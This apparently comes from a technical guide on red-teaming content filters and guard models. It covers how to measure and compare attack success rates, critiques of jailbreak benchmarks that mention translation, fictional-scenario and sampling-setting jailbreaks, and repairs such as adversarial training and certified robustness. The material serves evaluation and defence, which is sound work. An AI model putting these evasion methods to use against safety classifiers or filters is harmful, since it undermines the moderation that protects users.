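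If filters behave the same way, a tester can't assume that a trigger will work on posts similar to the training texts or fail on different ones. With only black-box access, the tester can't take the internal measurements either, and has to try the trigger on each model and task, and again whenever the provider updates a model or the software that runs it. In Delaunay's tests, one small model often changed its answers when it got two questions at once, but this almost disappeared after a software update, although the model itself was the same.

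## Measuring and comparing success rates

When testers compare several filters or search methods, a difference between two success rates may mean that one filter is weaker. It may also mean that the testers counted different things, allowed different numbers of attempts or tried too few texts.

### Units and denominators

Suppose the ticket forum collects 250 posts that break its resale rule. The filter flags 200 of them and misses 50. A tester runs a search on the 200 flagged posts, using 100 queries per post on average, and finds a valid variant for 80. This one test gives at least four rates:

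| What the rate describes | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts that the search gets past the filter | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| All prohibited posts that the search gets past the filter | 80 / 250 | 32% |
| Prohibited posts that get through, reworded or not | 130 / 250 | 52% |
| Queries that produce a valid flip | 80 / 20,000 | 0.4% |

The 40 percent figure is the usual attack success rate, because most studies attack only texts that the classifier gets right. This rate works well for comparing searches on one filter, but it can make a weak filter look good. Suppose another filter flags 100 of the 250 posts, and the search gets 30 of those through. Its attack success rate is 30 percent, but counting the 150 posts it never flagged, 180 of the 250, or 72 percent, get past it.

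The success rate against the same filter can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per variant or per seed text. If each variant has an independent 5 percent chance of flipping the verdict and the tester tries 20 variants per seed, the share of seeds with at least one flip is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

The calculation assumes that variants succeed independently, which is doubtful for variants of the same text. With 20 variants per seed, if 5 percent of the seeds flip with every variant and the rest never flip, the per-variant and per-seed rates are both 5 percent. If every seed flips with exactly one variant, the per-variant rate is still 5 percent, but the per-seed rate is 100 percent. A reader can't convert one rate into the other, so the tester has to report both.

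Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measured both kinds of rate for BERT on IMDB reviews. A search for substitutions flipped the label on more than 89.7 percent of the reviews, changing 4.5 words on average. But in more than 90 percent of the regions they sampled around the reviews, random substitutions left the label unchanged with a probability above 0.9. The search result is a better guide to what a determined scalper could do, and the random result to what happens when ordinary members reword their posts.

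Estimating the random rate for a single text takes many queries. Under the bound that Yang and colleagues use, an estimate within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ requires ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) random variants. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, that is 738 variants.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They write about jailbreaks, techniques for getting a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse, but most of the argument applies equally to filters.

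A success rate in red-teaming is an estimate, like a survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65 percent of patients in a trial survive for three years on a new treatment, compared with 40 percent on the standard one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. Anyone who calls the new treatment better is also making a claim about other patients, using the observed rates to estimate two unknown rates in a wider population. What a red-teaming success rate estimates depends on what counts as success, which texts the tester wants to draw conclusions about, and the conditions of the attack, such as access and number of attempts.

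Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate measures the quantity it is supposed to.

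One study reported an 89 percent success rate for a method that varies a chatbot's sampling settings, and 31 percent for one that adds an optimized suffix. These rates don't show which method is better, because the first method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed and the second had one. If each response has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 responses is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

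In their own tests, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20 percent across most sampling settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above, which is enough over 49 attempts. In another test, each unmodified request was sent 50 times at a very random setting, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on the same chatbot, though with a different judge.

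Validity can fail even when the attempts match. One cause is poor seed texts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities and found that complying would clearly break the policy for only one of them. Another is error in the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack has succeeded. Write α for the true success rate, t for the share of real successes that the judge counts, and f for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

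measured rate = t · α + f · (1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. If the judge counts 76 percent of real successes and 16 percent of failures as successes on the first system, the measured rate is 0.46. If it counts 90 percent and 30 percent on the second, the measured rate is 0.60. The second system looks much weaker, although only the judge's mistakes differ. In a filter test, the judge decides whether a variant that flipped the filter's decision still has the same correct label, so the correction for invalid variants must be estimated separately for each filter and each search method.

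### The case for leaderboards

A leaderboard gives every entry the same test and ranks the results. There is a strong case for this when papers would otherwise choose their own conditions, because a change in candidate words or constraints can easily be mistaken for a better search method. When Yoo and colleagues held both fixed, beam search and particle swarm consistently ranked at or near the top, the kind of stable result a leaderboard needs.

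Chouldechova and colleagues reply that standardizing the test isn't enough, because the same judge can make different errors on different systems. They cite a study in which attacks had a success rate of 24 percent against one chatbot and 40 percent against another under a rule-based judge. When a language model judged the responses, the rates were 64 and 36 percent, which reversed the order.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight jailbreak methods on three small chatbots. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu had the highest success rate, 96.0 percent, when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but the lowest, 2.7 percent, when a language model checked whether the response was useful. On one chatbot, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

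The number of attempts allowed also changed which method did better. A method that rewrites requests succeeded 64 percent of the time when it could generate up to 25 responses per request, while one that uses fictional scenarios succeeded 32 percent of the time with only one. With at most five responses each, the rewriting method succeeded 16 percent of the time and the scenario method 66 percent. The size of this reversal is uncertain because the change also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, and the test used only 50 requests with no repeat runs. Testing a method with only one setting can also mislead. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested nine settings of one method. The best setting had a success rate of 69 percent and the average was 39.7 percent, but the rate was 88 percent when success with any setting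 counted.

These objections apply mostly to leaderboards that give each entry a single number. A leaderboard can reasonably rank search methods if it fixes the seeds, target, candidates and constraints, reports results at several budgets, and checks the labels. Ranking filters is harder because the leaderboard has to include a new search against each one. A fixed list of known attack texts would have missed Jev's weaknesses in Liu and colleagues' tests. But with a new search, the ranking will partly reflect how well that search suits each filter.

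### Intervals for a proportion

Even a valid comparison can come down to chance if there are too few seeds. The usual 95 percent interval, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for large tests, is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of seeds. For 12 flips from 40 seeds, this gives 30 percent plus or minus 14 points, or 16 to 44 percent.

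Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, and less often with smaller samples. The formula also breaks down when every attempt has the same result. If a search fails on all 20 seeds, the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero.

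They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, both of which are available in standard software. The ends of the Wilson interval are the two values of p that solve (p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96. Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If an attack flips the classifier's label on 12 of 40 seed texts, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its success rate is (0.348 ± 0.150)/1.096, or 18 to 45 percent. For 60 flips from 200 seeds, the observed rate is still 30 percent, but the interval narrows to 24 to 37 percent. For no flips from 20 seeds, the interval is 0 to 16 percent.

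### Grouped variants, paired tests and repeat queries

These formulas assume independent observations, and variants of the same seed aren't independent. Suppose a tester makes 20 variants of each of 50 seeds. All the variants of ten seeds flip the verdict, and none of the others do. The rate per variant is 200/1,000, or 20 percent. Treating the 1,000 variants as independent gives a margin of 2.5 points. But the test effectively contains only 50 independent observations, so the correct margin is about 11 points.

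Most cases fall between full dependence and independence. Miller's clustered standard error handles them by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring. With s for each result (1 for a flip, 0 otherwise) and s̄ for the overall rate,

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over seeds of [ Σ over that seed's variants of (s − s̄) ]² )

On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error, which treats questions about the same passage as a group, was about three times the ordinary standard error. Bowyer and colleagues say the clustered error can still be too small when there are few groups, and they prefer a Bayesian model of the groups.

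Another common approach is to resample whole seeds. The program draws 50 seeds at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the variants of each, and recalculates the rate. It does this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, uses this method for attack tests, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same principle for paraphrases of a question. *Cortex* also counts an adaptive search as one trial, however many steps it takes. The variants in the search depend on earlier answers, so a tester shouldn't treat them as separate attempts.

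Comparing two filters on the same seeds can make the result more precise. Suppose a search flips 80 of 200 posts before a filter is retrained and 64 of them afterwards, with 24 posts flipping only before retraining and 8 only afterwards. If the tester treats the two results as separate samples, the difference is 8 points plus or minus 9.4, which could easily be chance. Miller's paired formula uses the difference for each post and reduces the margin to 5.4 points, which makes a real improvement likely. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both grouped and paired results.

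If scores vary between identical requests, the tester also has to repeat queries, as Liu and colleagues did before accepting a flip. Repeats make each seed's result more reliable but don't add seeds. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the estimate by a third, and asking four times halves the variance. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

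### Success against query budget

A success rate at one query budget doesn't show how quickly the searches succeeded. The tester can show this by recording the query at which each search first finds a valid flip. Suppose the flips for ten seeds come after 30, 60, 90, 150 and 400 queries, and five searches fail at the limit of 500. The success rate is then 30 percent at 100 queries, 40 percent at 200 and 50 percent at 500. One run at the largest budget gives the success rate at every smaller budget, provided that the limit doesn't affect how the method searches.

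Success-rate curves for different methods often cross as the query budget grows. On film and Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues found that ranked searches did best with few queries, but full greedy and beam search overtook them with larger budgets. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that TextFooler started well and then leveled off, while another search went higher after a few hundred queries. In the hard-label tests in *TextHacker* (2022), a genetic search and particle swarm lagged far behind up to about 2,000 queries, then improved rapidly. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final success rate mostly reflects the tester's choice of query limit.

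A flat curve doesn't prove that the remaining texts are safe, because the search may have missed variants that fool the classifier. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) compared a search with a check of every permitted variant in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They allowed up to three typing errors per film-review sentence and had trained the classifier to resist such changes. Its accuracy against the search was 74.9 percent. When they checked every variant, up to 1.4 million for one sentence, the classifier was right on all of them for only 25.8 percent of the sentences.

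With synonym swaps, which allowed at most 5,136 variants per sentence, the two figures were much closer, at 76.8 and 74.6 percent. A failed search is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when there are few possible variants. A black-box tester can sometimes check them all. A 20-word post with ten candidates per word has only 200 one-word variants, and if none changes the decision, the post is safe from those 200 changes on that version of the filter. Allowing two changes raises the total to 19,200. The 0 to 16 percent interval above covers only how the same search would do on other seeds, and a better search could succeed far more often.

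### Thresholds and false alarms

All of these rates also depend on the filter's threshold. Suppose the ticket forum's filter scores the risk of each post from 0 to 100, so a lower threshold is stricter. The tester runs a new search at each threshold on the prohibited posts that the filter flags, and also submits 1,000 ordinary harmless posts. The figures are invented, but the middle row matches the earlier example:

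| Threshold | Prohibited posts that get through, reworded or not | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (loose) | 180 of 250 (72%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| 40 (moderate) | 130 of 250 (52%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| 20 (strict) | 60 of 250 (24%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

A comparison of thresholds needs to count the harmless posts flagged as well as the violations missed. Suppose the forum gets 1,000 posts a day, of which 20 break the rule, and every scalper rewords posts as well as the search does. Moving from the moderate threshold to the strict one would catch about six more scalping posts a day and flag about 108 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged post, since a short wait for a moderator is much less harmful than automatic deletion.

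It is essential to run a new search at each threshold. A search against a threshold of 40 stops as soon as a score falls below 40, so many of its variants will score in the high 30s. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch most of these, so reusing them to test the new threshold would greatly overstate the filter's improvement.

Training a model to resist attacks can also lower its accuracy on unaltered text. Huang and colleagues' training method raised the share of sentences that the model classified correctly under every permitted typing error to 73.1 percent, but accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2 percent, compared with 79.8 percent after normal training. To compare two filters fairly, the tester can set each one's threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless posts, say 4 percent, and then compare how many violations each one misses.

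## What tests of content filters show, and which repairs help

Pinneri and Louizos found that content filters can change their verdicts when a text is simply paraphrased, with no attempt to fool them. They tested two sizes each of three guard models, Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. They had Qwen 1.5, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, write responses to prompts about minority groups and paraphrase each response. Qwen also judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded the rest.

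The label flip rate is the share of responses with at least one paraphrase that scores on the other side of the threshold from the original. The table gives this rate for three ranges of the original score, where 1 is safest.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | In between | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% |
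| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% |

The first column matters most for a filter, because a flip there is a missed violation if the response really was unsafe. But some of these flips are probably correct verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos checked the paraphrase judge against human similarity ratings and report a precision of over 90 percent, but that counts only its most confident answers, which include just 6.5 percent of the true paraphrases. Across all its "yes" answers, precision is 64 percent, so more than a third of the accepted pairs were not close paraphrases by the human ratings. In one published pair, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence is ordinary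 security advice, so the higher score may well be right.

The paraphraser may also explain part of the gap between the columns. A language model trained to avoid offensive text could soften a hostile statement while rewording it, which would flip labels from unsafe to safe but rarely the reverse. Becker and colleagues saw signs of this with a different small paraphraser. They read one set of ten rewrites and found that four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group.

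### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also propose a repair, which is to fine-tune the guard model until it gives all the paraphrases of a response similar scores. For each set of paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, a program picks one target score p̂, and training reduces the average distance from it:

loss = (1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

The method needs no labelled texts, so the result depends on how the program picks the target score. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. Using their mean, 0.55, would teach the model that the response is safe, although three of the five scores indicate that it is unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds and check whether the distribution is skewed. If it has a tail of high scores, as in this example, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.35. If it has a tail of low scores, the target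 is the 75th percentile, and if it is symmetric, the target is the 40th.

Using the mean as the target made flips rare, but largely because the models rated more responses as safe. Using the skewed target cut the average flip rate across the six models from 36 to 15 percent. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human safety labels, rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five of the models and fell by 0.1 points for the sixth.

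The drop in flips is harder to interpret than the gain in accuracy. The average weights the three score ranges equally, even though the confidently unsafe range seems to contain few responses. The flip rate for one range can also improve without any verdict changing. Pinneri and Louizos rescaled the scores with a temperature, which can't move a score across 0.5 and so couldn't change a verdict. ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle range still fell from 50 to 3 percent, because the rescaling moved responses from one range to another. Consistency training moves scores too, so some of its gain may have the same cause. A single flip rate over all responses would avoid the problem.

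The researchers also tested the repaired models on styles that were not in the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe responses fell for all six models, but flips among confidently safe ones rose for three. The researchers did not run an adversarial search for the worst paraphrases, so these results give little indication of how the repaired models would hold up against one.

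### Repeating a study of hate-speech detectors

HateBench by Shen and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues repeated, measured how well detectors recognize hate speech written by language models and how often adversarial rewording gets it past them.

The replication mostly reproduced the original detection results. On the original texts, the best detector, TweetHate, had an F1 score of 0.844, compared with 0.864 in the original study. All but one of the other detectors also scored within 0.035 of their original results. Detectors again did much worse on posts written by people, with F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.66, and most of these scores were at least 0.1 lower than in the original study.

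Nearly every detector raised many false alarms on statements about gay people, a result absent from the original study. Perspective, for example, correctly flagged 87 hateful statements in this group but also flagged 508 that were not hateful. Becker and colleagues suspect that their thresholds were the cause, because they had chosen them to maximize the overall F1 score. A threshold that works well on average can evidently work very badly for one group, so it helps to count false alarms separately for each group.

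Becker and colleagues also reproduced the success rates for adversarial rewording when they reused the original 120 texts. Most were within 1 point of the published figure, and the largest difference was 3.5 points. But when they drew 120 new texts at random from the same dataset, the rates were 6.2 points lower on average. The main suspected cause is a mismatch between two thresholds. The original study selected texts that OpenAI's model scored above a very low cutoff, then counted a text as evading the filter if it scored below a higher cutoff. Six of the original 120 texts scored between the two cutoffs, so they counted as successes before the search had changed anything.

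That mismatch involved only OpenAI's model, so it doesn't directly explain the lower rates on TweetHate. The original sample also had too few texts from jailbroken models (83 percent, compared with 95 percent in the pool it came from). With 120 texts, some of the difference could be chance.

OpenAI has since deprecated text-moderation, the model in the original study, so Becker and colleagues tested its successor, omni-moderation. They could still query Perspective, but couldn't tell whether Google had changed the model behind it. On the original texts, success rates against OpenAI's newer model differed from the old ones by about 5 percentage points on average, and most were lower. The success rate fell by 13 points for a search barred from changing words that name the targeted group. That comparison is more informative, because a text that no longer names the group may no longer be hate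 speech.

Even so, the least effective method got 71 percent of the original texts and 67 percent of the newly drawn texts past the newer model. Becker and colleagues judged that about 80 percent of its successful variants were still equally hateful, but they read only about ten variants per method, so the 95 percent interval is roughly 49 to 94 percent. The method's valid success rate is therefore between about a third and two thirds.

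### Nine kinds of altered text

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on comments from Jigsaw, a standard toxicity dataset, which they altered in nine fixed ways rather than searching for changes that would fool a detector. Seven of the alterations change the wording or spelling, for example by repeating letters, masking them or using abbreviations, and two add text around the comment. The test set has 1,294 comments for each kind of alteration.

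Nine existing detectors, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, averaged between 55 and 65 percent accuracy across the nine kinds of these texts, where guessing would score about 50. Their accuracy was 14 to 36 percent lower, in relative terms, than on ordinary text. Perspective, for example, fell from about 87 to 65 percent.

These figures combine missed violations with false alarms, so they don't show which kind of error increased. They also aren't comparable with the success rates in HateBench, which count only texts the detector had flagged. But they show that a detector can lose much of its accuracy to simple alterations not tailored to it.

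### Training on adversarial examples

The most obvious repair is to add the variants that fooled the filter to its training data, with their correct labels. This works best against the kinds of alteration the filter was trained on. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT classifier on one kind of altered text, it did well on that kind but performed close to chance on many of the others.

Training on all nine kinds of alteration together gave an average accuracy of 85.9 percent. Training on them one after another gave 78.3 percent, because the classifier became less accurate on the earlier kinds as it learned later ones. Kang and colleagues' system, ContiGuard, also learns the kinds one at a time, but it retrains on a few stored examples of the earlier ones and uses a language model to add notes on what each text probably means. It reached 86.5 percent, or 82.0 percent without the notes.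 That is only 0.6 points better than training on everything at once, so ContiGuard is mainly useful when new kinds of alteration keep appearing and retraining from scratch is impractical. The existing detectors scored far lower, but they hadn't been trained on these alterations.

The gain can disappear when a search looks for new variants. Morris and colleagues added variants of film reviews to BERT's training data, some from TextFooler and some from their version of it with strict constraints. They then ran both searches again on the retrained classifiers and found no significant change in robustness, possibly because they had generated the variants only once, before training. Ordinary accuracy also barely changed. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* reports better results when new variants are generated at every training step, so that they target the current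 classifier.

In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training helped modestly. They ran four kinds of attack on BERT classifiers that detect rumors in tweets, assuming that the attacker knows how the classifier works. The most successful attack flipped the classifier's label for 75 percent of the texts before adversarial training and 63 percent afterwards.

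Adversarial training can also make a filter worse if nobody has checked the variants' labels. If a search changes the price in the scalper's post from 90 to 40 and the tester adds the result to the training data labeled as prohibited, the filter will learn to flag people who sell at face value.

### Switching off attention heads

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) proposes a repair that needs no retraining. Models like BERT contain attention heads, components that each combine information from different words, and the base version of BERT has 144 of them. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how the classifier's errors on adversarial examples changed. They then permanently switched off the two heads whose removal helped most.

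They compared this with two forms of training. One adds small disturbances to the word embeddings, and the other, augmentation, mixes adversarial examples into the training data. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on Jigsaw comments and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary text, then on adversarial examples.

| Repair | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
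|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.5% / 0.0% | 82.3% / 0.2% | 86.2% / 0.0% |
| Two heads off | 94.7% / 66.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 85.5% / 29.8% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 95.0% / 42.7% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 86.9% / 38.7% |
| Augmentation | 88.7% / 65.8% | 83.6% / 59.1% | 82.9% / 45.3% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

On Jigsaw, switching off two heads looks like an excellent repair that costs almost nothing. But only 7.9 percent of the Jigsaw test comments are toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 92.1 percent on ordinary text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also varied the share of toxic comments, and the results for RoBERTa look very different:

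| Share of toxic comments | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost on ordinary text | 1.7 | 10.9 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 36.9 |
| Points gained on adversarial examples | 87.1 | 67.6 | 48.6 | 29.6 | 9.9 |

These rows make it possible to separate the effects on toxic and harmless comments. If a share r of the comments is toxic, and the repair changes accuracy by a points on toxic comments and b points on harmless ones, the overall change is

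r · a + (1 − r) · b

Solving this for the first and last columns gives values that also fit the three middle columns to within a point. On ordinary text, the repair makes the classifier miss about 41 more of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flag about 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. On adversarial examples, it corrects about 97 percent of the harmless comments and almost none of the toxic ones. The pattern is the same for BERT, where the repair makes the classifier miss about 21 more of every 100 toxic comments and corrects almost none of the adversarial toxic ones.

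The repaired Jigsaw classifiers mostly just flag fewer comments. This scores well on the adversarial examples because most of them were harmless comments that the attack had caused the classifier to flag. At most 583 of the 5,026 examples in BERT's set can be toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the attention heads this repair switches off detect toxic comments, which makes it a poor choice for a filter meant to catch violations.

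The ToxiGen results are more encouraging, though weaker. The same calculation suggests that switching off heads recovered about 14 percent of the adversarial toxic statements for BERT and 40 percent for RoBERTa. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points for any mix of toxic and harmless text. Augmentation gained more overall on ToxiGen without reducing ordinary accuracy, which fell by 6 to 11 points when augmentation was used on Jigsaw.

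The figures for disturbed embeddings also overstate the benefit, because they come from the best of ten passes through the training data. On Jigsaw, after one more pass, BERT's accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 42.7 to 10.9 percent and RoBERTa's from 69.0 to 12.4 percent.

The adversarial examples in these tests came from attacking the unrepaired classifiers, which is why those classifiers score close to zero. The tests therefore show whether a repair fixes known failures. Only a new search against each repaired classifier could show how easily an attacker would find new failures.

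### Averaging over rewordings and detectors

A filter can also score several versions of a post. In Chai and colleagues' method, a language model rewrites the incoming text several times, the detector scores the original and the rewrites, and the filter compares the average score with its threshold. Most of the rewrites will probably omit an odd word that fools the detector, so the word has less effect on the average.

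They derive a lower bound on the chance of a correct verdict. With N rewrites, σ² for the variance of the scores and δ for the distance between their expected value and the threshold,

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) · δ²)

This assumes that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, the bound is 0 for a single text and 0.9 when nine rewrites are added. The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful when one detector scores ten versions of the same message. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below half of σ². In this example, the bound would stay below 0.5 however many rewrites the filter uses.

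The test results are better evidence. The table shows attack success rates on the rumor data for some of the repairs tested, so lower is better. The last column gives the highest rate among the four attacks.

| Repair | Synonym swaps | Rephrasing by a language model | Highest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Training for similar outputs on clean and adversarial text | 42.0% | 37.6% | 56.5% |
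| Averaging over random synonym swaps | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Having a language model clean up the text | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Averaging over rewrites, one detector | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Averaging over rewrites, five detectors | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from having a language model rewrite the text. Cleaning it up alone brings the highest rate down to 34.5 percent, and averaging over several rewrites with one detector lowers it by only about 3 more points. Using five detectors helps more, presumably because they have different weaknesses. The method in the third row, which resembles Pinneri and Louizos's consistency training, helped against these attacks, but much less than rewriting did.

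Chai and colleagues' full system, ARHOCD, also learns how much weight to give each score and trains the detectors on adversarial examples. An attack that was not part of this training succeeded 13.2 percent of the time against ARHOCD, compared with 15.4 percent against the best competing system. Adversarial training still helped as one part of this larger defense, since accuracy under that attack fell from 82.9 to 79.3 percent without it.

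The method takes a lot of computing, because with ten rewrites and five detectors, each post needs 55 scores as well as the language model's work. The results don't show what happens to ordinary posts, and rewriting could introduce errors. If the language model softens a threat or drops a price, the average score will move toward "allowed". Before using the method, the ticket forum should check that rewrites of "face value 40 dollars, yours for 90 each" keep both numbers.

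Random rewriting also makes the filter harder to test, because the same post can get a different score each time. A search for adversarial examples may then fail only because of this noise, as in Raina and colleagues' tests, so a fair test should let the search repeat its queries and average the scores.

### Traps for universal triggers

Universal triggers allow a different kind of defense, because a search for one tends to find the sequence with the strongest effect. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2021) choose a few words as traps and train the classifier so that adding them to a text pushes the prediction strongly toward a particular label. A gradient search is then likely to find the traps, or words that affect the classifier in a similar way. A second classifier detects this effect and raises an alarm.

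"A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY: Using Honeypots to Detect Universal Trigger's Adversarial Attacks" reports that DARCY detected up to 99 percent of texts with triggers, with a false-alarm rate below 2 percent in most cases. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary text stayed within 1 percent of the original. Using several traps helped against attackers with different amounts of knowledge and skill.

A false-alarm rate of 2 percent may still be too high for a busy filter. On a forum with 1,000 posts a day, it would mean up to 20 false alarms daily, probably many more than the number of real triggers. The traps don't protect against edits tailored to a single text. An attacker who searches for a trigger on a surrogate model without traps also has no particular reason to find one that the traps would catch. A tester should therefore try transferred triggers as well as new searches on the protected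 filter.

### Certified robustness

A better search for attacks might still defeat any of the repairs described so far. Certified robustness rules this out for a defined set of changes by proving that none of them can alter the classifier's label for a given text.

One way to get such a proof is to take a vote over random versions of the text. Suppose the filter makes many versions of a post, replacing each word with a random one from that word's synonym list, then classifies each version and goes with the majority. Suppose each list has 20 words and shares 19 of them with the list of any permitted substitute. If a scalper swaps one word, 95 percent of the possible random versions stay the same, so the share that the filter flags can change by at most 5 points. After three swaps, 0.95³, or about 86 percent, stay the same, so the share can change by at most about 14 points. If the filter flags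 70 percent of the random versions of the original post, it will still flag a majority, at least about 56 percent, after any three permitted swaps.

The filter can only estimate from a sample what share of the random versions it would flag. Chai and colleagues explain that these methods therefore use the lower end of a confidence interval, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. A post with a closer vote gets no guarantee, because if the filter flags only 60 percent of the random versions, three swaps might reverse the verdict.

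The guarantee also doesn't apply to changes outside the permitted set. Chai and colleagues tested SAFER, a 2020 method of this kind (the "random synonym swaps" row in the table above). It lowered the success rate of synonym attacks from 58.3 to 47.2 percent but didn't help against rephrasing by a language model. They also point out that random swaps treat all words alike, whereas attackers concentrate on the words that matter most.

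Another approach trains the classifier so that a program can calculate limits on its output for every permitted change. Huang and colleagues used this approach against typing errors. The guarantee covered nearly three quarters of the film-review sentences, but ordinary accuracy fell by about 6 points. Unlike the other repairs, this one doesn't need testing against an adaptive search, because the proof covers every permitted variant the search could try.

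However, the proof shows only that the verdict stays the same across that set, not that it is correct, so someone has to make sure that every permitted change preserves the correct label. If the ticket forum's lists treated "90" and "40" as interchangeable, a certificate would guarantee the same verdict for a scalper and for a member selling at face value.

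## How to record and report what a test finds

The people who repair a filter are often not the ones who tested it, and they may start months later on a newer version, so they depend on the tester's records. There is little official guidance on what to record. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves red-teaming out of its best-practice document on evaluations, and the US draft practices that accompany NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* are for benchmarks. A 2025 red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is more useful. It covers systems built on language models, but most of its advice on records applies to any filter. Under the guide, the tester includes the records in the report, and after a repair someone uses them to repeat the attacks and check that the repair worked.

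### What a record has to hold

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report based on practice in software security. The report identifies the system, gives timestamps, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. For flaws in a system's outputs, it should also include statistics on how often the bad output appears. A report on a filter test needs all of this and some further details.

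The record should start with who authorized the test and what they allowed. Without this, the owner can't tell the tester's queries from a real attack, and an outside tester may be breaking the terms of service. A reader also needs to know whether the target was the live filter or a copy. Japan AISI warns that results from a staging or development environment may differ from those from the live system. Japan AISI also recommends reporting any high-risk scenario the team decided not to run. Otherwise a reader may assume the system passed.

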